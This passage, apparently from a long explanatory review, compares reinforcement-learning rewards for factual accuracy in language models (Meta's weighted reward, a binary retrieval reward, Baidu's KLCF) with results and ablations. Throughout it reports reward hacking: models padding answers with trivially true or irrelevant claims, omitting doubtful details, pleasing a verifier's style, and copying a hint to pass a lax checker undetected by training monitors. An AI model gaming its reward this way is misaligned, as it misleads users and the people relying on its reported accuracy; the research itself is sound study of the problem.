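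*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured a similar gain: checking took 234.5 seconds in sequence and 10.9 in parallel. The models processed about 334,000 tokens either way, so parallel checking saves time but not computation. In the Meta experiment, checking the claims took 32 GPUs, as many as updating the policy.

### Training the model

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. For training questions, they first tried to pick out factual ones from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but the model they used for this chose many poor ones. They then had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using WildChat prompts as examples of what people ask and prompts from LongFact, a factuality test set, as examples of questions that need facts. One of the new questions was "What is the purpose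 of a DNS resolver in a computer network?"

Chen and colleagues used about 3,000 of the questions for supervised training. The starting model wrote ten outputs for each question, and the one with the highest precision became the training target. To get a chain of thought, they put two handwritten examples in the prompt, in which the writer recalls facts, doubts some of them and leaves those out. In one, about Chicago's Haymarket Riot of 1886, the writer can't remember whether two or six people died at a rally the day before, and writes "multiple casualties" instead. The prompt also asks for as many specific details as possible. The model had therefore practised leaving out doubtful details before reinforcement learning began.

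GRPO training used the other 4,000 questions, in the Dr. GRPO version, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer. The policy generated four rollouts per question, which is a small group, and went through the questions once. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results on mathematics problems with eight rollouts than with four, and no further gain with twelve.

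For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the supervised model with DPO on 3,700 pairs of similar-length answers. In each pair, the preferred answer's precision was at least ten percentage points higher than the other's.

### Results

The tests covered six sets of factual prompts, including biographies, questions from real users and a set of difficult questions called Factory-Hard. The claim extractor and verifier were the ones released with VeriScore, not the Llama model used in training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the starting model's to give the win rate. The averages were:

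| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model made 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22.1, while making more supported ones. The supervised stage alone had improved precision but cut detail by a quarter, and reinforcement learning then raised detail above its original level. The chain of thought and the answer both lengthened quickly early in GRPO training, then levelled off.

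DPO reached almost the same precision, so the case for online training depends on detail and win rate. But the GRPO model also had a reward for relevance, which was not considered in choosing the DPO pairs. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the precision term alone, the win rate was 43.5%. So of the 16.6-point difference in win rate between DPO and the main GRPO model, about 6 points came with the switch to online training and about 11 with the relevance term.

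When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the trained model gave a clearly more trustworthy answer than the starting model, but some of it was filler. The starting model named a founder and an exact founding date, wrote that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year, and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a staff psychiatrist. The trained model wrote that the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736 and that its emergency department is among the busiest in the city, without naming a founder or giving a number of visits. It gave both the address and the founding year twice, and added that Bellevue, "like many healthcare facilities", played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic.

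The gains varied considerably between test sets. On LongFact and on FAVA, a set of information-seeking questions, precision rose by about 20 points while the number of supported claims stayed almost the same. On Factory-Hard, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with 671 billion parameters, scored only 22.3% and 10.9 on the same questions. It seems unlikely that the trained model, with 8 billion parameters, stores more information about these obscure subjects, and the reward added no new facts. The trained model was probably making broader statements around each subject, which are easier to support. Factory-Hard was also the only set on which GPT-4o rated the starting model's answers better more often than the trained model's, which had a win rate of 47.1%.

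### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with different weights. The figures below are again averages over the six test sets.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
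| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward scored precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' warning that a reward for factuality alone teaches the model to write much shorter and less detailed answers, and they don't reconcile the two. The extra 1 in the precision term removes the incentive to write only one or two claims, and Dr. GRPO removes a bias towards short answers, but neither explains why detail increased.

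A likelier explanation is that precision also rewards padding an answer with obviously true claims. If 28 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding ten that are certain to be supported raises the precision term from 0.68 to 0.75. A policy can therefore improve its score by cutting doubtful claims or adding obvious ones, and this one seems to have done both. The win rate of 43.5% is consistent with this explanation, and Chen and colleagues also suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

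Whether answers get longer or shorter may also depend on how stable the training run is. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics with an online form of DPO and found that short answers were more likely to be correct early in training. The policy collapsed into extremely short answers in unstable runs, while its answers gradually grew longer in stable ones.

**Precision and detail.** Adding a small reward for detail also raised precision, to 74.5%, the highest in the table. Precision rose because the policy added about eight supported claims per answer while keeping roughly the same ten unsupported ones. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. The model had the second-highest number of supported claims in the table, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's only 36.9% of the time.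 This is a clear case of reward hacking, and a developer who tracked only precision and detail would have missed it.

**Precision and relevance.** Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with using the precision term alone, this lowered precision by 1.6 points and gave one fewer supported claim per answer, which looks like a very good tradeoff.

This is the main model, and it was trained with λ = 0, which removes the detail term from the reward. The paper's headline results therefore come from training with only two of the three reward terms it presents, and the detail term did not contribute to the 23% increase in detail. The relevance term did not cause the increase either, since detail was slightly higher without that term.

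With λ at 0.01, answers contained 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported claims than the main model's, so about one in three of the added claims lacked support. The win rate fell to 51.8%, but the paper gives no error bars, so the drop may be noise. Chen and colleagues consider both settings reasonable, depending on whether users want directly relevant answers or more detailed ones.

With λ at 0.1, the policy made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Precision hardly changed, even though answers averaged 17.0 unsupported claims, compared with 10.8 for the main model. The detail term is useful for adjusting how much the model writes, but this experiment gives little evidence that it is necessary.

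### How strong the evidence is

No person checked these answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to cost. They acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They used different models to check answers in training and in testing, which reduces this risk. But both checkers follow the same procedure and search with Google, so a policy that learned to write claims that are easy to look up would appear more accurate in both. Some of the 23-point gain could also come from leaving out true statements that are hard to confirm, since VeriScore counts those as unsupported.

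The win rate measures helpfulness, not accuracy. In the same paper, the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat a comparable chat model in 68.0% of comparisons even though its precision was 13 points lower.

The reward produced much weaker results in an outside test. *Only Say What You Know* trained five models with it, as a baseline for a rival method, and scored them with VeriScore running on GPT-5. For Llama-3.1-8B, average precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B also gained about ten points of recall but lost two points of precision. On three Qwen3 models, which could already reason before answering, neither precision nor recall changed by much more than two points.

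This was not an exact replication. The paper does not give its values of λ and μ, its formulas leave out the extra 1 in the precision term, and it describes standard GRPO with both of the divisions that Chen and colleagues removed. Researchers also tend to tune a baseline less than the method they are promoting. Even so, the results on Factory-Hard are strikingly different. Chen and colleagues saw Llama's precision more than double, while in the rerun it fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The starting scores, 22.2% and 58.9%, are so far apart that the two sets of figures are hardly comparable, and the choice of checker may account for much of the gap. Both experiments found an increase in detail for Llama models, but the large gain in precision has not been reproduced.

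The role of the KL penalty is even less clear. Chen and colleagues say their loss includes one, but they omit it from the formula and give no value for β in the text or the appendix. For details of the online training they refer to Lanchantin and colleagues, who used the same software library, starting model and learning rate, and set β to 0.001 in their GRPO runs. If Chen and colleagues kept that value, the penalty was very weak.

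They did not vary the penalty either, so its contribution is unknown. Assuming every run in the ablation used the same β, the penalty was evidently not enough to keep answers relevant, because the win rate fell to 43.5% with the precision term alone and to 36.9% with the detail term added, and recovered only when the reward measured relevance directly.

All six test sets ask for facts, so the results don't show whether the model kept its other skills, such as mathematics and programming. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by another group (Chen and colleagues), later reported that reinforcement learning with a graded reward improved factuality but lowered quality elsewhere.

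## Rewarding only answers without any error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tests a much simpler reward than the Meta group's weighted sum of precision, detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one at Meta, compare the whole answer with a set of retrieved documents:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

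Chen and colleagues' binary retrieval-augmented reward gives 0 to an answer with thirty correct claims and one wrong date, the same score as an answer that is wrong throughout. It gives 1 to "I don't know". They contrast it with graded rewards such as factual precision, which give partial credit.

### Checking the whole answer at once

The training prompts came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that the Meta group had also tried. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select prompts with checkable factual content. They searched Google for each prompt and stored up to ten web pages in advance, so training needs no live searches. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages.

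When the policy writes an answer, BM25, a keyword-matching method, picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens each from the stored pages, for about 4,000 tokens of evidence. Qwen3-32B, an open model, then reads the evidence, the prompt and the full answer, and returns a score with a short reason. Under its instructions, leaving information out is not an error, and a statement missing from the documents passes unless something in them contradicts it.

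This single pass needs one verdict and no searches, whereas VeriScore needs 30 searches and 30 verdicts for an answer with 30 claims. The saving matters because a run typically lasted 2,000 steps, each with eight rollouts for each of 16 prompts. That makes about 256,000 answers, sixteen times as many as in the Meta experiment.

### How a strict reward can still teach something

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts, so it learns nothing from a prompt on which every rollout fails. *SEVA* (2026), which trains an agent to verify facts, argues that a binary reward will cause this problem whenever an output has several required parts and the model can't reliably get them all right. This seems to apply to long answers. If 12% of answers pass, as in the earlier example with 20 claims per answer, all eight rollouts fail on 36% of prompts, and this rises to 92% if only 1% of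 answers pass.

The verifier rejects only answers that contain a contradicted claim, which probably keeps the pass rate high enough for training to work. If each claim independently had a 55% chance of being supported, the rate in the study by Song and colleagues, fewer than one in 100,000 answers with 20 claims would be fully supported. If each claim instead had a 3% chance of being contradicted, 54% of those answers would pass. Real errors are not independent and the rates vary between models, but avoiding contradictions is much easier than having support for every claim.

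A single score for the whole answer also penalises the correct parts of an answer that contains an error, as *BALTO* (2026) points out for answers based on supplied documents. Graded rewards have the same problem to a lesser degree, since an answer with one error in thirty claims still scores well.

### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues trained the open reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. In the table below, long-form hallucination is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and WildHalu. Short-form hallucination is the share of wrong answers, averaged over PopQA (questions about entities of varying fame) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). AlpacaEval is a length-adjusted win rate on general instructions, which GPT-4.1 judges.

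| Model and reward | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Graded (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| Graded (VeriScore) | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
| Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Other methods were much less effective at reducing hallucination. DPO on answers with high VeriScores lowered the 8B model's long-form hallucination rate to 53.4%, and supervised fine-tuning on such answers lowered it only to 60.9%. Using a judge's score for general quality as the reward raised the rate to 65.4%.

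The binary reward's advantage over the graded reward differed between the two models. With the 8B model, the binary reward made long answers only about three points more accurate than the graded reward did, but it avoided the graded reward's loss of more than twelve points on AlpacaEval. With the 4B model, the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by only about three points, and the binary reward's larger advantage was in accuracy.

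In the biographies, the 8B model became more accurate by cutting an average of about 16 unsupported claims from each one. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a very good result for a reward that doesn't count detail, although the Meta group reported that its reward increased detail.

The 8B model learned to abstain on short questions. It declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By these figures, correct answers fell from about 20% of all PopQA questions to 18%, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, the trained model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

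The model also kept most of its other skills. Its average over ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming rose from 61.6 to 62.2, although its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions, fell by two points. The graded reward lowered the ten-benchmark average to 59.6. Nearly all of that loss came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares open-ended answers. The average over the other eight, which include tests of mathematics and programming, fell only from 67.8 to 67.4.

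### Padding and omission

Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore exploited the reward by adding correct but irrelevant information and by replacing details with trivially true general statements. Both raise factual precision. Such claims don't increase the binary reward, because they can't improve the score of an answer that already passes or make an answer with an error pass.

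The formula for the optimal policy leads to the same conclusion. Every answer that passes has the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps these answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Chen and colleagues cite this property as the reason their method preserves a model's abilities. A graded reward changes these proportions, especially when β is small. At β = 0.001, one extra percentage point of precision multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, whether the gain comes from better facts or from padding.

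The binary reward, however, creates a stronger incentive to omit things. Adding a claim that is 95% certain to pass lowers the expected reward, whereas under a precision reward it would usually be worth adding. Only the KL penalty and the starting model's habits counteract this incentive. The group's own experiment with the KL penalty produced short, uninformative answers, although a summary of the paper for general readers says that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter ones.

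### The KL ablation and early stopping

In that experiment, Chen and colleagues varied β. At 0.001, the model learned to write brief answers that said little, which reduced hallucinations but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative and it kept its general abilities.

The paper also lists 0.001 as the setting for its main 8B model, whose AlpacaEval score fell by less than one point. The failure at 0.001 can't have come from that run, so the ablation presumably used the 4B model. If so, a penalty that worked for one model was too weak for a smaller one from the same family, and neither value is a reliable general recommendation.

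Chen and colleagues say the difference arises because the stronger penalty forces the policy to stay informative. But the formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e³³³ at β = 0.003 and by e¹⁰⁰⁰ at β = 0.001, so failing answers practically disappear at both values and the two optimal policies are nearly identical. More likely, the lighter penalty let the policy move further in the time available. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a heavier penalty acted much like stopping training early.

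Chen and colleagues also used early stopping to limit drift, allowing a loss of at most 10% on any utility benchmark. They therefore ended the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, half the usual number. The 8B model trained on VeriScore still finished 23% below its starting AlpacaEval score, well past the limit. The unequal training times also complicate the comparison. With another 1,000 steps, the graded reward might have matched the binary one on accuracy, though probably with an even greater loss of quality.

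### Was the graded reward a fair opponent?

The graded reward in this comparison was the percentage of supported claims, apparently without the terms for detail and relevance that the Meta group had proposed. Their absence could explain much of the lost quality, since adding the relevance term raised the win rate by about 11 points in the Meta group's own tests. Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that precision alone is a poor reward, but not that all graded rewards are poor. The binary reward also lacks a relevance term, yet the 8B model maintained its AlpacaEval score, which counts in the binary reward's favour.

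It is unclear how much the relevance term helps. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the Meta reward with and without the relevance term, and the two runs behaved alike. Compared with the starting point in the same setup, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But these runs used only a tenth of the published training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward also stayed flat, so they are weak evidence of what the term would do in a full run.

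Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler, meaning supported claims that don't address the prompt. They found it in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and the figure was between 36% and 46% for every method they tested that produced long answers. The reward rose with the amount of filler, but this experiment gives no evidence that using the reward increased filler.

Chen and colleagues tried three other rewards to find out which features of theirs mattered:

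- **A binary version of VeriScore.** An answer scored 1 if its VeriScore reached 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its usefulness still declined. An answer can pass this test with many errors, and padding can still lift it over the threshold, so a reward of 0 or 1 is not enough by itself.
- **The share of claims that the evidence does not contradict.** This has the same leniency as the binary reward but gives partial credit. The policy responded with correct statements that were less relevant, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
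- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The same verifier read the whole answer but graded it. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly.

The last two are the best evidence against partial credit because each keeps an important part of the original method. Testing a graded reward with a relevance term would also have been useful.

### A re-run on five models

*Only Say What You Know* comes closer to that test, because it re-runs the graded reward with detail and relevance included. It also trains the same five models with the binary reward. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over five sets of long-form questions.

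| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards' results never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward helps the smaller Qwen3 models much. On Qwen3-8B, the binary reward raised precision from 60.2% to 62.7% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 76.2%.

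The re-run differs most from the original experiment on biographies. Chen and colleagues reported that the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in the re-run it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The paper gives no value for β when describing its baselines, and a heavy penalty or a short run could explain why the Qwen3 models changed so little. The Llama models first needed supervised training to learn to reason, and the two rewards then produced almost the same scores, so the supervised stage may account for much of the gain. The re-run provides no independent support for the claim that the binary reward is better, though it does not refute the original findings.

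The paper's own method, which uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, outperformed both rewards. VeriScore checks each step in the model's chain of thought, and a step counts as reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, keeping what follows from reliable steps and removing or softening the rest. The model learns to produce the reliability labels and the revised answer. On Qwen3-8B, this raised precision to 70.8% and lowered recall to 73.1%, for an F1 of 69.11. Training Qwen3-8B further to match Qwen3-14B's predictions on the 8B model's outputs raised the F1 to 70.63.

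This method can remove one doubtful part of an answer and keep the rest, which neither reward can do directly. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the method may have benefited more than the binary reward from adapting to VeriScore.

### Claims that no document contradicts

The binary reward's most obvious weakness is that it doesn't penalize invented claims that the documents don't mention. Suppose a biography contains five supported claims and five invented details about the subject's schooldays, which none of the stored pages cover. Its factual precision is 0.5, but its binary reward is 1. If the policy replaces one invented detail with a wrong birth year, the binary reward falls to 0. Training could therefore teach a model to replace easily checked errors with ones that are impossible to check.

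A graded score for each claim avoids giving full credit in such cases. In *FARCA* (2026), the verifier assigns each claim a number h between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it, and the claim's score is 2h − 1. A well-supported claim scores close to 1 and a contradicted one close to −1. If the evidence is neutral, the claim scores 0, so an invention of this kind adds nothing.

The results on biographies suggest that the 8B model did not exploit this weakness much. The evaluation counted claims as hallucinations if the evidence contradicted them or was inconclusive. If the model had moved its errors to topics that the documents don't cover, the number of unsupported claims would have stayed high, but it fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. Those five make up more than a third of all the remaining claims and could include inventions that the training verifier would have passed.

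Leniency also has a benefit. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A lenient verifier can avoid many of these wrongful rejections.

### What training does with a verifier that accepts errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a more extreme case. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward. The paper's task does not involve factual knowledge. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, has to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and an answer is correct only if every replacement is right. But the verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint in which only those two digits are right, so copying the hint earns the full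 reward.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 40% answers that it rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

This result shows a limit of the argument that a binary reward preserves the distribution of passing answers. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so the optimal policy would keep them in their original proportions. If the two were about equally common at the start, as in the training mixture, about half the model's answers should have ended up correct. Instead, the easier behaviour of copying the hint became dominant. GRPO changes weights that affect many prompts at once, and a general habit like this can spread much faster than the skill of applying the rules.

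Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N), let s be the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that group more likely. In an idealised version of training, q grows when

$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In simple simulated choice problems, correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5.

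The starting share of accepted errors therefore matters for factuality training too. Training with a lenient verifier may improve a model that seldom invents uncheckable details but harm one that often does. The digit task is artificial, with a shortcut placed in every prompt, so its figures don't predict how large the effect would be in biographies.

Rewards and other training logs aren't enough to detect whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The policy receives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same distribution, and no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the cases. A KL penalty likewise can't guarantee a solution, because it contains no information about which accepted answers are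 true.

Additional checks can help. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers for errors, then adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. The model answered 97.2% of test questions correctly when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

In factuality training, an audit could search for evidence on each claim in a sample of accepted answers, but its labels would be much less reliable than those in the digit task. If the audit used VeriScore, and the rates in the human check by Amatya and colleagues held, people would judge about a third of the flagged claims to be supported.

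## Rewards drawn from what the model already knows

The rewards in the last two sections depend on web pages retrieved for each question. Another approach builds the reward from the model's own knowledge, so that the policy learns to state what it knows and no more. Reinforcement learning adds few new facts, so developers can estimate what a model knows before training and then score answers without searches. The consistency score that Tian and colleagues tried in 2023 also needed no searches, but their model lost correct facts along with errors.

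*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese internet company Baidu, presents a method, KLCF, meant to avoid that loss. The paper distinguishes a model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in pretraining, from its expressed knowledge, which it states in its answers. A reward for precision alone reduces errors by shrinking the expressed knowledge. KLCF also rewards the policy for expressing more of what the original model knew.

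### A checklist made before training

The Baidu group sampled what the model knows because nobody can list it all. The pretrained model wrote eight varied answers to each of about 13,000 training questions. A smaller model extracted the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, compared each one with passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labelled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A last step removed duplicates and minor details from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced about 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11.

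Sampling eight times helps find facts that the model recalls only occasionally. A fact that appears in 30% of the model's answers has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples, and one that appears in 10% has a 57% chance.

Scoring an answer during training then took 2.0 seconds with parallel processing, about a fifth as long as with VeriScore, and used less than 1% as many tokens. But much of the checking had moved to an earlier stage, where about 106,000 answers, eight per question, must be checked against Wikipedia. A training run with eight rollouts per question and two passes through the data produces about 212,000 answers. For a single run, the method therefore halves the number of answers that need checking, and it saves more when developers reuse the checklists.

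### The KLCF reward

Suppose an answer states c checklist facts correctly, contradicts d of them and leaves out m. It also makes N claims in total, on or off the checklist, and a truthfulness model gives each claim a score s between 0 and 1. The three factual rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+d+m} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+d} \qquad R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

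The precision term here, unlike factual precision, covers only checklist facts. The truthfulness term covers the whole answer. With the weights that the Baidu group preferred, the total is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The general term comes from a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The format term deducts reward if the chain of thought and the answer are not inside the required markers.

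If an answer correctly states six of the 11 facts on a checklist, contradicts one and omits four, and its average truthfulness score is 0.9, the factual part of its reward is 0.80. Correctly stating one of the omitted facts would add about 0.03. An answer with no claims scores 0 on all three factual terms, so the policy can't do well by refusing to answer. By contrast, the binary reward in the previous section gives full marks to "I don't know".

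The truthfulness model is a copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supported and refuted claims from the sampling stage to label claims as true or false. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the 14B version was right 83% of the time. The pretrained model already scored 81% with a few examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning added little. If true claims are the positive class, the Baidu group's F1 score on this test implies that the model labels about 21% of the refuted claims as true.

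The main runs train pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with no supervised stage, using GRPO with β set to zero, so there is no KL penalty. The 14B policy's KL divergence from its starting point still levelled off at about 0.005. If that figure is an average per token, the total over a 700-token answer is about 3.5 nats. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that online training stays fairly close to the starting model without a penalty. The policy's behaviour still changed, with outputs growing from about 100 tokens to about 700.

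### The length penalty

KLCF's length penalty applies only to the answer. Answers of up to 850 tokens are not penalized, and those above 2,048 lose a full point. Because the penalty doesn't affect short answers, the recall term has to discourage answers that are too short.

Long answers need a separate deduction because padding can raise the truthfulness term, just as it raises factual precision. Suppose an answer has 20 claims with an average score of 0.8. Adding 20 obvious truths that each score 1 raises the average to 0.9 and the total reward by 0.05, more than the policy would gain from recalling another checklist fact. The general term may also encourage length if its reward model prefers longer answers. If the length deduction grows evenly between the two limits, padding an answer from 700 to 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.125, which outweighs the 0.05 gain.

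The Baidu group did not report a run without the length penalty, so the penalty's effect on factuality is unknown. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) provides the closest evidence, from a different system trained directly from a pretrained model on general tasks. Without a length penalty, that system's answers grew rapidly while its chains of thought stayed about the same length, which the paper describes as reward hacking. With the penalty, both grew moderately. KLCF might behave similarly without a penalty, but its answers could grow more slowly because its checklist gives no credit for general padding.

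In the KLCF runs, the average length deduction stayed close to zero. The Baidu group credits the penalty with stopping responses from growing beyond around 700 tokens, and this may well be right, because a penalty can limit length even if the policy seldom incurs it. But by then the policy had also raised its checklist recall from about 0.4 to 0.75, so it may have had few facts left to add.

### What KLCF gained

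On the biographies used for FActScore, precision rose from 36.6% to 55.0% for the 7B model, from 46.8% to 61.2% for the 14B and from 40.0% to 59.3% for the 32B. The 14B model also gave more detail on LongFact, where its recall, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, rose from 61.4% to 77.6%, or roughly ten more supported claims per answer. Precision there rose by only two points.

A second set of runs started from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and compared KLCF with GRPO using FActScore as the factual reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, the FActScore reward raised precision from 53.2% to 64.7% but lowered recall from 50.3% to 47.2%. KLCF raised precision less, to 59.7%, but also raised recall, to 66.3%. On LongFact, GPT-4.1 preferred the KLCF model's answers to the starting model's in 79.3% of comparisons, but preferred the FActScore-trained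 model's answers to the starting model's in only 29.6%.

The ablation shows most clearly what each factual term does. All the runs below start from the pretrained 14B model, and the win rates compare their answers with that model's own.

| Weights: recall, precision, truth | Biography precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
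| Before training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 69.5% | 49.0% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

The checklist alone barely improved precision, because it doesn't penalise errors on points outside the checklist. The truthfulness term alone gave the most accurate answers but nearly halved recall on LongWiki. Most of the damage came with removing the recall term (the third to fourth trained rows), which lowered LongWiki recall by about 25 points and the LongFact win rate from 94.6% to 49.2%. An explicit reward for coverage therefore seems essential here, unlike the detail term in the Meta group's reward, which was optional.

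The win rates above 90% are measured against a pretrained model that nobody has trained to answer questions, and the judge would probably prefer almost any competent assistant to it. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing rows with one another than for judging absolute quality. On Factory-Hard, the win rate falls steadily as the truthfulness term gains weight, so even the preferred setting gives up some perceived quality for accuracy.

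The Baidu group also tested a truthfulness term that scored only claims missing from the checklist, to avoid re-judging facts already verified. This version did slightly worse on most measures. The researchers blame gaps in the checklist and the narrower range of claims scored.

A version for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, replaces the general term with a KL penalty. In an answer about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the original model gave the wrong birth date and Oxford college. The trained model corrected both, but it also wrote far more, including passages about Clooney's professional networks, impact and critics that contain hardly any checkable facts. At least in this example, combining a length penalty with a KL penalty did not prevent padding.

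These evaluations are not fully independent of the training data, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked the claims in both, mostly against the same copy of Wikipedia. Systematic mistakes in that checker could have shaped the reward and then inflated the scores.

### When the reward model hallucinates

KLCF's truthfulness model is itself a language model, so it can also be wrong about facts it hasn't learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied how such mistakes affect training. They fine-tuned reward models to recognise correct answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and varied only the labels on unfamiliar examples, which required facts the model hadn't learned. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones. When they were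 all incorrect, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

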